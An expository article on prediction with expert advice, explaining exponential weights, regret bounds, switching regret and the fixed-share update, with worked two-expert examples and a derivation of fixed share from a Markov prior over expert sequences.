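# Tracking the best expert when it changes: fixed-share weighting and its computational cost

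## Combining expert forecasts with exponential weights

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning concerned with data that arrive one item at a time. A forecaster must predict a long series of outcomes. Before each outcome, it receives predictions from several experts and combines them into its own. An expert can be a person, a statistical model, a neural network or a fixed formula, as long as its prediction is available before the outcome. The forecaster's goal is to keep its total loss close to the best expert's without knowing in advance which expert that will be.

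Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, trace the problem of prediction from expert advice to the work of James Hannan and Thomas Cover in the 1950s and 1960s. Around 1990, computer scientists, among them Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Volodya Vovk, developed the weighting rule on which most later work builds. Tracking the best expert is a harder version of the problem, in which the best expert changes over time. The usual method for it, fixed share, slightly modifies that weighting rule, so this section describes the unmodified rule first.

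Several machine-learned weather models now match the physics-based systems that national services run. In *AdaWeather*, Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe that none of these models is consistently ahead across variables, lead times and weather regimes, so they combine the models' temperature forecasts for India.

### The game and the regret

There are N experts and n rounds. György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, describe each round as a move in a repeated game between the forecaster and an environment:

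1. Each expert announces a prediction.
2. The forecaster, having seen all N predictions, announces its own.
3. The environment reveals the outcome.
4. The forecaster and every expert take a loss, which a fixed formula computes from the prediction and the outcome.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) describes the problem using daily rain forecasts. Each morning, you hear the experts' probabilities of rain and choose your own. In the evening, once it has either rained or stayed dry, you and each expert get a score.

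Nobody assumes anything about how the outcomes arise. They may follow a probability law, drift, or come from an opponent who has studied the forecaster's method. This makes a small total loss an impossible goal, because on most sequences of rain and no rain no method does better than guessing. A goal relative to the experts is still possible: on a patternless sequence the experts do badly too, and on a sequence with a pattern that one expert has caught, the forecaster has to find that expert quickly. The measure is the regret:

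regret = (forecaster's total loss over n rounds) − (total loss of the best single expert over the same n rounds)

The best expert is the one with the smallest total loss at the end, so the forecaster competes with an expert who can only be identified in hindsight. A useful guarantee bounds the regret for every sequence of outcomes and every set of expert predictions.

Two loss formulas recur throughout this subject. Logarithmic loss applies when the prediction is a probability, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain has a logarithmic loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if it stays dry. The unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Square loss is the squared distance between prediction and outcome. With rain coded as 1 and dry as 0, the same forecast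 has a square loss of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

Total logarithmic loss, measured in bits, is also roughly the length of the file that a compressor would produce if it coded each symbol using the forecaster's probabilities, as Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) point out in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*. Regret is then the number of extra bits compared with using the best expert's probabilities throughout.

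### The weighting rule

Exponential weights keeps one number per expert. Write Lᵢ for the total loss of expert i so far. Its weight is

wᵢ = (1/N) · e^(−η Lᵢ)

and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions, that is, Σ wᵢxᵢ divided by W, where xᵢ is expert i's prediction and W is the sum of all the weights. After the outcome, the forecaster multiplies each weight by e to the power of minus η times that expert's latest loss. The whole procedure needs N stored numbers and N multiplications per round, however long the game has lasted.

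The number η is the learning rate. When η is near zero, all the weights are almost equal and the forecast is close to a plain average. With a very large η, nearly all the weight is on the expert currently ahead.

Two experts start with equal weights, under logarithmic loss with η = 1. One gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.3, so the forecaster predicts 0.55. It rains. Under this loss, e^(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, so the forecaster multiplies the weights by 0.8 and 0.3. The first expert's share rises from 0.5 to 8/11, about 0.73. This is Bayes' rule applied to the hypotheses "expert 1 is right about every round" and "expert 2 is right about every round". For other losses, the forecaster still multiplies each weight by e^(−η·loss), but these factors are no longer the probabilities the experts gave.

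### Why the regret stays below (ln N)/η

The regret guarantee requires the loss to be exp-concave. A loss is exp-concave for a given η if e^(−η · loss) is a concave function of the prediction, so its value at an average of several predictions is at least the average of its values at those predictions. For such a loss, the regret of exponential weights with N experts is at most (ln N)/η for every number of rounds n.

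The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at 1.

- In each round, W shrinks by the factor Σ vᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ), where vᵢ = wᵢ/W is expert i's share of the weight and ℓᵢ its loss in that round.
- The forecaster predicts the average with exactly those shares. By exp-concavity, the factor is therefore at most e^(−η · forecaster's loss in that round).
- Multiplying over all n rounds, the final W is at most e^(−η · forecaster's total loss).
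- But the final W is a sum of positive terms, one of which belongs to the best expert. So it is at least (1/N) · e^(−η · best expert's total loss).

Put the last two lines together, take logarithms and divide by −η:

forecaster's total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + (ln N)/η

Warmuth (2006), in the tutorial *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences*, presents the same argument through a potential, −(1/η) ln W, which starts at zero and rises in each round by at least the forecaster's loss. The forecaster's total loss is therefore at most the final potential, which is bounded because W is always at least the best expert's current weight.

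For logarithmic loss the property holds at η = 1, with equality, since e^(−loss) is linear in the prediction. With a thousand experts, the regret is therefore at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. For square loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026) shows that the second derivative of e^(−η(p−y)²) in p has the sign of 2η(p−y)² − 1. This is never positive when η ≤ 1/2, so the regret is at most 2 ln N. On a wider interval from a to b, Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, give the admissible rate as 1/(2(b − a)²). For temperatures spread over 40 degrees, the regret bound becomes 3,200 ln N squared degrees. The largest possible loss in a single round is 1,600 squared degrees, so with ten experts the regret over the entire game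 is at most about 4.6 times that loss.

The starting weights need not be equal. If expert i starts with weight πᵢ instead of 1/N, the same four steps show that the regret against that expert is at most (1/η) ln(1/πᵢ). This bound grows only logarithmically as the starting weight shrinks. Nearly all the later theory of switching comes from applying it to a well-chosen list of "experts".

The weighted average does not give the best possible constants for square loss. Vovk found a more refined prediction, and Warmuth reports that it reduces the factor in front of ln N from 2 to 1/2 for square loss and leaves it at 1 for logarithmic loss. Haussler and colleagues proved that no forecaster can improve on these two factors in general.

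### Losses that are only convex

Absolute loss, |p − y|, is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is no larger than the average loss, but it is not exp-concave for any η. Without exp-concavity, regret can keep growing with the number of rounds n. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the outcomes are fair coin tosses. Any prediction has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, so the forecaster's expected loss is n/2. The better expert loses about √(n/(2π)) less on average, because heads and tails rarely come out even. Over 10,000 rounds, the average regret is about 40.

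Under square loss, in the same game, the forecaster who predicts 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 per round, or 2,500 in total, while the better expert's total is about 4,960. The forecaster gains from the experts' disagreement when the loss is curved, but not under absolute loss.

For losses that are convex and lie between 0 and 1, exponential weights still works, with a weaker guarantee. György and colleagues give a regret of at most √(n ln N), using a learning rate of 2√((ln N)/t) in round t, so the forecaster need not know n in advance. *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the version with a constant rate η, where the regret is at most (ln N)/η + nη/8. The second term arises because these losses may have no curvature. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) attributes it to a quadratic remainder added in every round, and notes that this applies to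 any piecewise linear loss, such as the pinball loss used for forecasting quantiles. A smaller η reduces the remainder but slows the shift of weight towards good experts. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / n), where it equals √((n/2) ln N).

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the convex bound is 107, or about 0.01 per round, compared with 2.3 nats in total for logarithmic loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the best achievable worst-case regret for absolute loss is √((n ln N)/2) to leading order. This matches the tuned bound above, so no method can remove the square root. Calder and Drenska studied exact optimal play in bounded games of this kind and proved that, with six or more experts, no adversary who follows one fixed pattern of ranks plays optimally throughout.

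A problem's class can depend on the form of the forecast as well as on the loss. Dhanuka and colleagues score probability distributions for temperature with the continuous ranked probability score, which reduces to absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The score still allows a regret of order ln N, because the forecaster can give a spread-out distribution when experts disagree.

### When the best expert changes

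All of these guarantees compare the forecaster with a single expert over all rounds, so they don't show how well it tracks a change in the best expert. Suppose two experts, A and B, start with equal weights under logarithmic loss with η = 1. For ten rounds, A assigns probability 0.9 to the outcome that occurs and B assigns it 0.1. After that, they swap.

Each of the first ten rounds multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so after ten rounds they are 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion to one. From round 11, each round divides the odds by 9, so it takes ten more rounds for the odds to return to even.

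| Round | Odds on A before the round | Forecaster's probability for what happens | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 387 million to 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 15 | 531,441 to 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 9 to 1 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 21 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The forecaster takes about two rounds to shift most of its weight to A at the start, but ten rounds to shift it away after B becomes the better expert. It loses 1.7 nats over the first ten rounds and 22.3 over the second ten, while B loses 1.1 over the second ten.

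The two weights are equal exactly when the two total losses are equal, which happens after round 20 for any learning rate η. A smaller η only makes the odds less lopsided. If A had led for a thousand rounds, B would need another thousand to catch up. An expert that assigns probability zero to an outcome that then occurs has weight zero permanently.

Still, after 20 rounds, A, B and the forecaster have each lost 24.1 nats, so the regret is exactly zero, below the bound of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Regret compares the forecaster with the best single expert, and both experts did poorly over the 20 rounds. Following A for ten rounds and then B would have lost only 2.1 nats, but that sequence was not one of the candidates. In the Bayesian reading, the forecaster's prior puts half its probability on "A throughout" and half on "B throughout". A switch from A to B has zero prior probability, so its posterior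 probability stays zero whatever the evidence.

The effect also appears on real data. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character with two simple models, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The second model has far more to learn, so the first predicts better for about 100,000 characters and builds a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. After that the second model predicts better. The Bayesian mixture of the two, which is exponential weights with η = 1, keeps behaving like the first model until about character 310,000, when the second has made up the whole deficit. Both models are crude, as van Erven and colleagues say, and a serious compressor would use neither. But the example shows that the best expert can change even when the source of the data does not,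 here because the better model took time to train.

A mixture of two equally weighted models loses at most one bit more than the better model. The mixture stayed within this bound but still lost some 40,000 bits more than a forecaster who switched models at the right moment. Van Erven and colleagues consider the mixture sensible for anyone satisfied with doing about as well as the best single model. To gain those 40,000 bits, a forecaster needs a benchmark that can also switch experts, and regret against that benchmark is called switching regret.

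## What it means to compete with a sequence that switches

A switching sequence is a list i₁, i₂, …, iₙ that names one expert for every round. Its total loss is the loss of expert i₁ in round 1, plus the loss of expert i₂ in round 2, and so on to the end. It has k switches if the named expert differs from the one before in exactly k of the rounds 2 to n. Those k switches cut the rounds into k + 1 segments, and within a segment the list names the same expert throughout. Switching regret with k switches is

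regret = (forecaster's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any switching sequence with at most k switches)

When k = 0, switching regret is the ordinary regret against the best single expert. Allowing more switches can only improve the benchmark, so switching regret never decreases as k grows. The forecaster doesn't know in advance which experts the best sequence uses or when it switches between them.

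*Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) traces guarantees of this kind to a 1994 paper by Littlestone and Warmuth. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) develops the theory in more detail. Many authors call the same quantity "tracking regret" or "shifting regret", and some count segments instead of switches. Adaptive regret is a different measure, the forecaster's largest regret against the best single expert over any unbroken stretch of rounds.

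### Counting the sequences

How much a forecaster must pay for competing with switching sequences depends on how many of them there are. A sequence with exactly k switches comes from these choices:

- The first expert can be any of the N.
- The switches fall in k of the n − 1 gaps between consecutive rounds, which leaves C(n − 1, k) possibilities.
- At each switch, the next expert can be any of the other N − 1.

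Multiplying them gives the number of sequences, M:

M = C(n − 1, k) · N · (N − 1)ᵏ

and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln M = ln N + k ln(N − 1) + ln C(n − 1, k)

The last term lies between k ln((n − 1)/k) and k ln((n − 1)/k) + k, so k ln(n/k) approximates it fairly well when switches are rare. Since n/k is roughly the average segment length, each switch adds about the logarithm of the segment length plus the logarithm of the number of experts to switch to.

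With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and five switches, there are 8.2 × 10¹² ways to place the switches and 10 × 9⁵ = 590,490 ways to choose the experts, which makes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences. The logarithm of this count is 43.0 nats, of which 2.3 come from the first expert, 11.0 from the five later ones and 29.7, more than two thirds, from the switch times. Including the sequences with fewer than five switches makes almost no difference, because the sequences with exactly five outnumber them by about 1,800 to one.

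The count treats a return to an earlier expert like any other switch, and it requires each switch to lead to a different expert. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) allows a "switch" to the current expert to keep the exposition simple, so it has (k + 1) ln N in place of ln N + k ln(N − 1). In the example this adds half a nat. With only two experts it adds k ln 2, which is the entire term for naming the later experts, since a switch from one expert can only lead to the other.

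### Every sequence as an expert

A switching sequence is itself an expert, because before each outcome it makes the same prediction as the expert it names for that round. György and colleagues call it a meta expert, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call it a compound action in *Prediction Learning and Games* (2006). A forecaster can therefore run exponential weights unchanged over all M sequences, each with starting weight 1/M.

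The proof for N experts does not depend on where the experts come from, so it also applies to this exhaustive method. For an exp-concave loss, the method's switching regret is at most (ln M)/η. In the example, this bound is 43.0 nats under logarithmic loss, or 0.043 nats per round, and 86 under square loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1.

In the example where experts A and B swap roles after ten of 20 rounds, 38 sequences of experts switch once and two never switch. The exhaustive method's regret against the best of these 40 sequences is therefore at most ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats. The best sequence loses 2.1 nats and the exhaustive method loses 5.6, compared with 24.1 for ordinary exponential weights.

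The overhead is even smaller relative to the gain in the *Dorian Gray* experiment, where the right switch of models saved about 40,000 bits. There are about 620,000 sequences with one switch over the first 310,000 characters, and the logarithm of that number is 19 bits.

Under logarithmic loss, ln M is also the length of a message. *Hierarchical Partitioning Forecaster* (2023) describes the regret as the number of bits needed to encode the competing sequence: log N bits for the first expert, log(N − 1) bits at each switch to specify which other expert comes next, and more bits for the positions of the switches. Someone who knew the best sequence in the example could send it in about 62 bits and then compress the data with its probabilities. A forecaster who doesn't know the sequence has a loss within about 62 bits of the length of the compressed data. Bousquet and Warmuth describe Herbster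 and Warmuth's bounds similarly, with the additional loss proportional to the number of bits needed to encode the best partition of the rounds.

The exhaustive method requires too much computation. In the example it keeps 4.8 × 10¹⁸ weights. A computer that updates a billion weights per second would need more than 150 years for a single round, and at eight bytes per weight the list would fill 39 exabytes. Larger k makes both problems much worse, since the number of sequences grows roughly like N(nN/k)ᵏ. The method also requires n and k in advance to list the sequences.

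Almost all of this work is duplicated. Two sequences that match through round t have the same losses and weight up to then, even if they differ later. The guarantee requires only the weighted average, which depends on the total weight on each expert, not on how that weight is divided among the sequences.

### How much of the price is unavoidable

Under logarithmic loss, no forecaster can guarantee an excess loss below ln M over the best switching sequence when there are at least as many possible outcomes as experts. Suppose that expert i always gives probability 1 to outcome i. There are M series of these outcomes that change at most k times, and each has a switching sequence that predicts it perfectly and loses nothing. The forecaster's probabilities, multiplied over the rounds, give a probability for each whole series, and these add up to 1 over all possible series. At least one of the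 M series therefore gets a probability of 1/M or less, and on that series the forecaster loses at least ln M. So the exhaustive method's 43.0 nats is the best possible guarantee for ten experts and ten outcomes.

With only two outcomes, such as rain and no rain, this argument gives a weaker bound, but the growth with n remains. György and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound of order (k + 1) ln n for exp-concave losses, which they credit to Herbster and Warmuth and to Neri Merhav. In *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters* (1993), Merhav studied the compression of data whose statistics change abruptly at unknown points. He proved that, for almost every choice of the statistics and the change points, a code must use about log n extra bits for each change and about half of log n for each unknown parameter of each segment.

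A parameter here is a quantity like the bias of a coin, which can take any value in a range. The regret from learning it to the accuracy that n rounds allow grows with n in each of the k + 1 segments. With a finite pool, identifying a segment's expert adds at most ln N to the regret however long the game lasts, so only the regret from the k switch times grows with n. If the pool is finite and k = 0, the regret stays at ln N and the (k + 1) ln n bound does not apply. With one or more switches, k ln n and (k + 1) ln n are of the same order.

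For convex losses between 0 and 1, the exhaustive method has regret at most √((n/2) ln M), by the tuned bound for exponential weights with M in place of N. The table gives the regret bound and the computation required for ten experts and 1,000 rounds.

| Switches k | Number of sequences M | ln M (regret in nats, logarithmic loss) | Regret bound, convex losses between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.3 | 34 |
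| 1 | 89,910 | 11.4 | 76 |
| 5 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 43.0 | 147 |
| 20 | 4.0 × 10⁶¹ | 141.9 | 266 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10²³⁶ | 543.8 | 521 |
| no limit | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,302.6 | 1,073 |

Here too, part of the growth is unavoidable. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) outline the reason in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, where they divide the rounds into k + 1 equal blocks and make each block a hard problem of its own. In the coin-tossing game under absolute loss, for example, the average regret is about 40 over 10,000 tosses and about 20 over 2,500. If the 10,000 tosses are divided into four blocks of 2,500, a sequence with three switches can follow the better expert in each block, so the average regret is at least about 80. In general this bound grows like √((k + 1)n).

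The exhaustive bound is larger by a logarithmic factor. Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, give the order √((k + 1) n ln(Nn/(k + 1))) and say that it cannot be improved in general. However, Assos and colleagues cite a method by Pasteris and colleagues (2024) whose regret is of order √(kn) when the forecaster chooses a point in a convex region. Mixing two experts is such a problem, because the forecaster only chooses a weight between 0 and 1. For convex losses, ln M is therefore a good guide to the regret but does not determine it exactly.

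### When the benchmark may switch every round

The last row of the table removes the limit on switches, and both guarantees become vacuous. The convex bound of 1,073 exceeds 1,000, the most anyone can lose in 1,000 rounds. Gopalan and Seethamraju (2015) make the same calculation for general n in *Lecture 8* of a course on online prediction. With all Nⁿ sequences as experts, the bound becomes n√((ln N)/2), which grows in proportion to n.

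No other method does better, as the same coin-tossing game shows. A sequence that can switch every round can use whichever of the two constant experts is right on each toss, so the best sequence loses nothing. The forecaster still loses on average at least 1/4 per round under square loss and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 under logarithmic loss. Its average regret therefore grows at least linearly, and after 1,000 rounds it is at least 250 under square loss and 693 nats under logarithmic loss.

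The exhaustive method fails if all Nⁿ sequences start with the same weight. For any choice of experts in past rounds, equally many sequences continue with each expert. Sequences that have done well gain weight, but that weight is split equally among the experts for the next round, so the forecast is always the experts' plain average. The forecaster can learn from past losses only if it favours sequences that stay with an expert for a while.

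The benchmark can still switch often. For bounded losses, *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that a randomised forecaster's regret per round goes to zero as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than n/(ln n · ln ln n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n.

### Switching costs

Switching regret compares the forecaster with a benchmark that switches between experts, and the forecaster can change its own weights freely. Research on switching costs instead uses the best single expert as the benchmark and penalizes the forecaster for its own changes. The penalty makes sense when a forecaster can't average predictions and must commit to one expert per round, and when changing is disruptive, as in replacing a deployed model or moving a patient to another treatment. A forecaster who draws an expert at random in each round, with the weights as probabilities, may switch back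 and forth between two equally good experts indefinitely.

Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, consider a forecaster that incurs a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, plus a penalty of one unit whenever its choice differs from the previous one. An opponent fixes all the losses in advance. If the forecaster sees every expert's loss after each round, as in prediction with expert advice, regret is of order √(n ln N) with or without the penalty. If it sees only the loss of the expert it chose, it has to switch between experts to compare them, and the penalty raises the regret from order √(Nn) to order N^(1/3) n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, the factor that depends on n rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

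The paper determines which kinds of feedback in between cause the jump. It represents feedback as a graph in which an arrow from expert i to expert j means that choosing i reveals the loss of j. The regret stays at order √n, up to logarithmic factors, exactly when every pair of experts includes one whose choice reveals the losses of both. If some pair has no such expert, but every expert's loss is revealed by at least one choice, the regret is of order n^(2/3) times the cube root of the smallest number of experts that together reveal all the losses. If no choice reveals some expert's loss, the regret grows in proportion to n.

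When three experts are arranged in a circle and each reveals its own loss and the next one's, the regret rate is √n, although no expert reveals all three losses. If instead two experts reveal only their own losses and the third reveals all three, the rate is n^(2/3), because the forecaster can't compare the first two without choosing the third.

Another version limits how often the forecaster can change experts instead of adding a penalty for each change. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) proves that if the forecaster can change at most s times, with s well below √(n ln N), its regret against the best single expert is at least of order (n ln N)/s, even when it sees every expert's losses. For ten experts, a million rounds and 100 changes, that is about 23,000, up to a constant factor, compared with about 1,500 without a limit.

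None of these figures bears on how well a forecaster follows a changing expert, because the benchmark never changes.

### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret belongs to problems in which the forecaster chooses a point in a continuous region, such as a correction in degrees to add to a weather model's temperature. The benchmark is a path of points u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, one for each round, and the regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the path's. As *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes, the regret against an unrestricted path cannot stay below order n in the worst case. Something has to limit the path, and the usual choice is its length:

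P = ‖u₂ − u₁‖ + ‖u₃ − u₂‖ + … + ‖uₙ − uₙ₋₁‖

Zinkevich introduced this measure in 2003. He used it to prove a bound of order √n · (1 + P) for online gradient descent, which after each round moves its point a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

Path length and the number of switches can rank benchmarks in opposite orders. A correction that drifts from 0 to 1 degree over 1,000 days in equal daily steps has path length 1 and 999 switches. One that jumps between 0 and 1 degree five times has path length 5 and five switches. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) points out that splitting the rounds into segments at the switches is no longer informative when the benchmark may move a tiny amount in every round.

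If each expert is represented as a vector of weights, with 1 for that expert and 0 for the others, every switch moves the benchmark the same distance, so the path length is proportional to k, the number of switches. Switching regret is therefore the special case of dynamic regret in which the path visits only these N vectors.

A guarantee for switching regret can yield one for dynamic regret. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) does this by approximating the drifting benchmark with one that changes only at the start of each block of rounds. Suppose that moving the benchmark by a distance d changes its loss by at most d. Keeping it fixed within blocks of B rounds then changes its total loss by at most B · P, where P is the path length. With 1,000 rounds, P = 1 and B = 100, the loss changes by at most 100 and the approximate benchmark switches nine times, so the switching regret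 is of order √(10 × 1,000) = 100. Longer blocks mean fewer switches but a worse approximation, and the best compromise gives a regret of order n^(2/3) P^(1/3) over n rounds.

That rate is worse than the best dynamic-regret methods achieve when the forecaster moves freely. But *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* obtains the same rate, up to logarithmic factors and never below √n, for a forecaster that competes with a drifting path and also incurs a fixed penalty for each of its own moves. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) uses a less crude approximation than fixed blocks. It replaces the path with a random sequence that switches rarely, matches the path on average and stays close to it, so a switching guarantee carries over with a controlled error.

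## The fixed-share update

Fixed share comes within a few nats of the exhaustive method's guarantee while storing only one weight per expert. Herbster and Warmuth first published it at a conference in 1995 and gave the full analysis in a 1998 paper. Fixed share adds one operation to exponential weights. After each round, the forecaster redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the experts, so no expert falls so far behind that it needs hundreds of rounds to recover.

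### The two steps

Before each round, expert i has a share vᵢ of the total weight. The shares start at 1/N and always add up to 1, and the forecaster predicts the weighted average Σ vᵢxᵢ. Once it knows each expert's loss ℓᵢ in the round, it updates the shares in two steps.

The loss step multiplies each share by e^(−η·loss) and divides by the total:

uᵢ = vᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ e^(−ηℓⱼ)

The share step mixes the result with equal weights:

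new vᵢ = (1 − α) uᵢ + α/N

The loss step alone is ordinary exponential weights. The share step removes a fraction α of every expert's weight and then adds α/N to each of the N experts, so an expert whose weight is above 1/N loses more than it gains. The weights still sum to 1, because the amounts removed and the amounts added both total α.

Every expert therefore starts each round with a share of at least α/N. Even an expert that assigned probability zero to the actual outcome starts the next round with a share of α/N.

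Herbster and Warmuth's original version differs slightly, because each expert gives weight only to the other experts. If β is the fraction that each expert gives away, the share step is

new vᵢ = (1 − β) uᵢ + β (1 − uᵢ)/(N − 1)

The two versions give identical shares when β = α(N − 1)/N, because in the version used here an expert gets back 1/N of what it gives away. With two experts, α = 0.05 here is the same as β = 0.025 in the original, and with a thousand experts the two rates are almost equal. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, note that only values of β up to (N − 1)/N are of interest. At that value, which corresponds to α = 1, every share returns to 1/N after each round. Any larger value would give the worst experts the largest shares.

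### The two experts again

In the earlier example, expert A assigns probability 0.9 to the outcome that occurs and expert B assigns it 0.1, and they swap these probabilities after ten of the 20 rounds. With α = 0.05 and η = 1 as before, fixed share behaves as follows.

| Round | Share on A before the round | Forecaster's probability for what happens | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
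| 2 | 0.880 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.972 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| 12 | 0.779 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| 13 | 0.293 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.032 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Two rounds after the swap, B holds about 0.7 of the weight. The odds on A before round 11 are only 35 to 1, compared with 3.5 billion to 1 without sharing, and each round after the swap divides them by about 9. A's weight settles at 0.972 after about five rounds, so B would recover just as quickly if A had led for a thousand rounds.

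Over the 20 rounds, fixed share loses 6.7 nats, compared with 24.1 for ordinary exponential weights, 5.6 for the exhaustive method and 2.1 for the best sequence with one switch. In the first ten rounds fixed share loses slightly more than ordinary exponential weights, 2.0 nats against 1.7, because it keeps almost 3% of the weight on B. This adds about 0.025 nats to its loss in every round in which A is ahead, which is negligible over ten rounds but adds up to 25 nats over a thousand.

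Recovery is slower when the experts perform more alike. An expert that starts from the lowest possible share, α/N, and then beats the others by g nats per round needs roughly ln(N/α)/g rounds to catch up. With ten experts and α = 0.005, the logarithm is 7.6, so catching up takes about 76 rounds if the advantage is 0.1 nats per round and about four if it is 2 nats.

### From the exhaustive method to N numbers

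The share step may look like an ad hoc repair, but fixed share is the exhaustive method with different starting weights. The exhaustive method, which runs exponential weights over whole switching sequences, gave equal starting weights to all sequences with at most k switches. Now let every one of the Nⁿ sequences take part, and set their starting weights with a random procedure:

- In round 1, pick one of the N experts at random, each with probability 1/N.
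- In every later round, keep the current expert with probability 1 − α. Otherwise redraw: pick one of all N experts at random, possibly the same one again.

The starting weight of a sequence is the probability that this procedure produces it. The rate α is strictly the probability of a redraw, and the probability of an actual change of expert is α(N − 1)/N. Moving from one expert to a particular other one has probability α/N, and staying has probability 1 − α + α/N. A sequence with k switches therefore starts with weight

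(1/N) · (α/N)ᵏ · (1 − α + α/N)^(n − 1 − k)

so each extra switch reduces the starting weight by a large factor. Such a distribution, in which the next expert depends only on the current one, is a Markov prior.

The derivation rests on three facts.

1. A sequence's losses add up over the rounds, so its weight is its starting weight times one factor e^(−ηℓ) per round. The factor for a round depends only on the expert that the sequence names in that round. This is true because an expert makes the same prediction whether or not the sequence followed it before.
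2. The probability of the next expert depends only on the current expert. Two sequences that name expert j now have the same chances of naming expert i next, however different their pasts.
3. For any beginning of a sequence, the probabilities of all its continuations add up to 1. The forecaster can therefore ignore the rounds still to come, and it need not know n.

By the third fact, only the first t entries of a sequence affect the forecast in round t. Let Gₜ(i) be the total weight, before round t, of all t-round sequences that name expert i in round t. These sequences all share expert i's prediction for that round, so the exhaustive method's forecast is the average of the N experts' predictions, weighted by Gₜ(1), …, Gₜ(N). It remains to show that these totals, divided by their sum, equal the shares vᵢ that fixed share computes.

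In round 1, each group contains a single sequence with weight 1/N, which is also the starting share.

Suppose the claim holds in round t. A sequence that names i in round t + 1 is a t-round sequence, ending in some expert j, with one more step added. Its weight is the old weight times the loss factor of j in round t, times the probability of moving from j to i. By the first two facts, both new factors are the same for every sequence in group j, whatever it did before. They can be taken outside the sum over the group, which leaves the old group total:

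Gₜ₊₁(i) = Σⱼ (probability of moving from j to i) · e^(−ηℓⱼ) · Gₜ(j)

The probability of moving from j to i is α/N, plus 1 − α if i and j are the same expert. Inserting this gives

Gₜ₊₁(i) = (1 − α) · e^(−ηℓᵢ) Gₜ(i) + (α/N) · Σⱼ e^(−ηℓⱼ) Gₜ(j)

The sum on the right equals the sum of the new group totals over all i. Dividing by it turns the first term into (1 − α)uᵢ and the second into α/N, which is the share step. The claim therefore holds in round t + 1 and, by induction, in every later round.

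We can check the two-expert example by hand. With α = 0.05, the probability of staying with the same expert is 0.975 and the probability of switching is 0.025. Before round 2 there are four possible sequences of experts.

| Experts named in rounds 1 and 2 | Starting weight | Factor from round 1 | Weight before round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.4875 | 0.9 | 0.43875 |
| B, A | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 0.00125 |
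| A, B | 0.0125 | 0.9 | 0.01125 |
| B, B | 0.4875 | 0.1 | 0.04875 |

The sequences that name A in round 2 have a total weight of 0.44 and those that name B have 0.06, so A's share is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88. The fixed-share update gives the same result, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.88. By round 20 there are more than a million sequences, but fixed share still uses only two weights, one for each expert.

Mourtada and Maillard write out the induction for any Markov prior, including one whose probabilities change from round to round. Bousquet derives the original version from Bayes' rule in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*. There, the loss step updates the probability that each expert is currently the best, given the latest outcome, and the share step computes the probability that each will be the best in the next round.

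At α = 0, only the N sequences that never switch experts have weight, so fixed share is ordinary exponential weights. At α = 1, all Nⁿ sequences start with the same weight, so the forecast is always the plain average of the experts' predictions.

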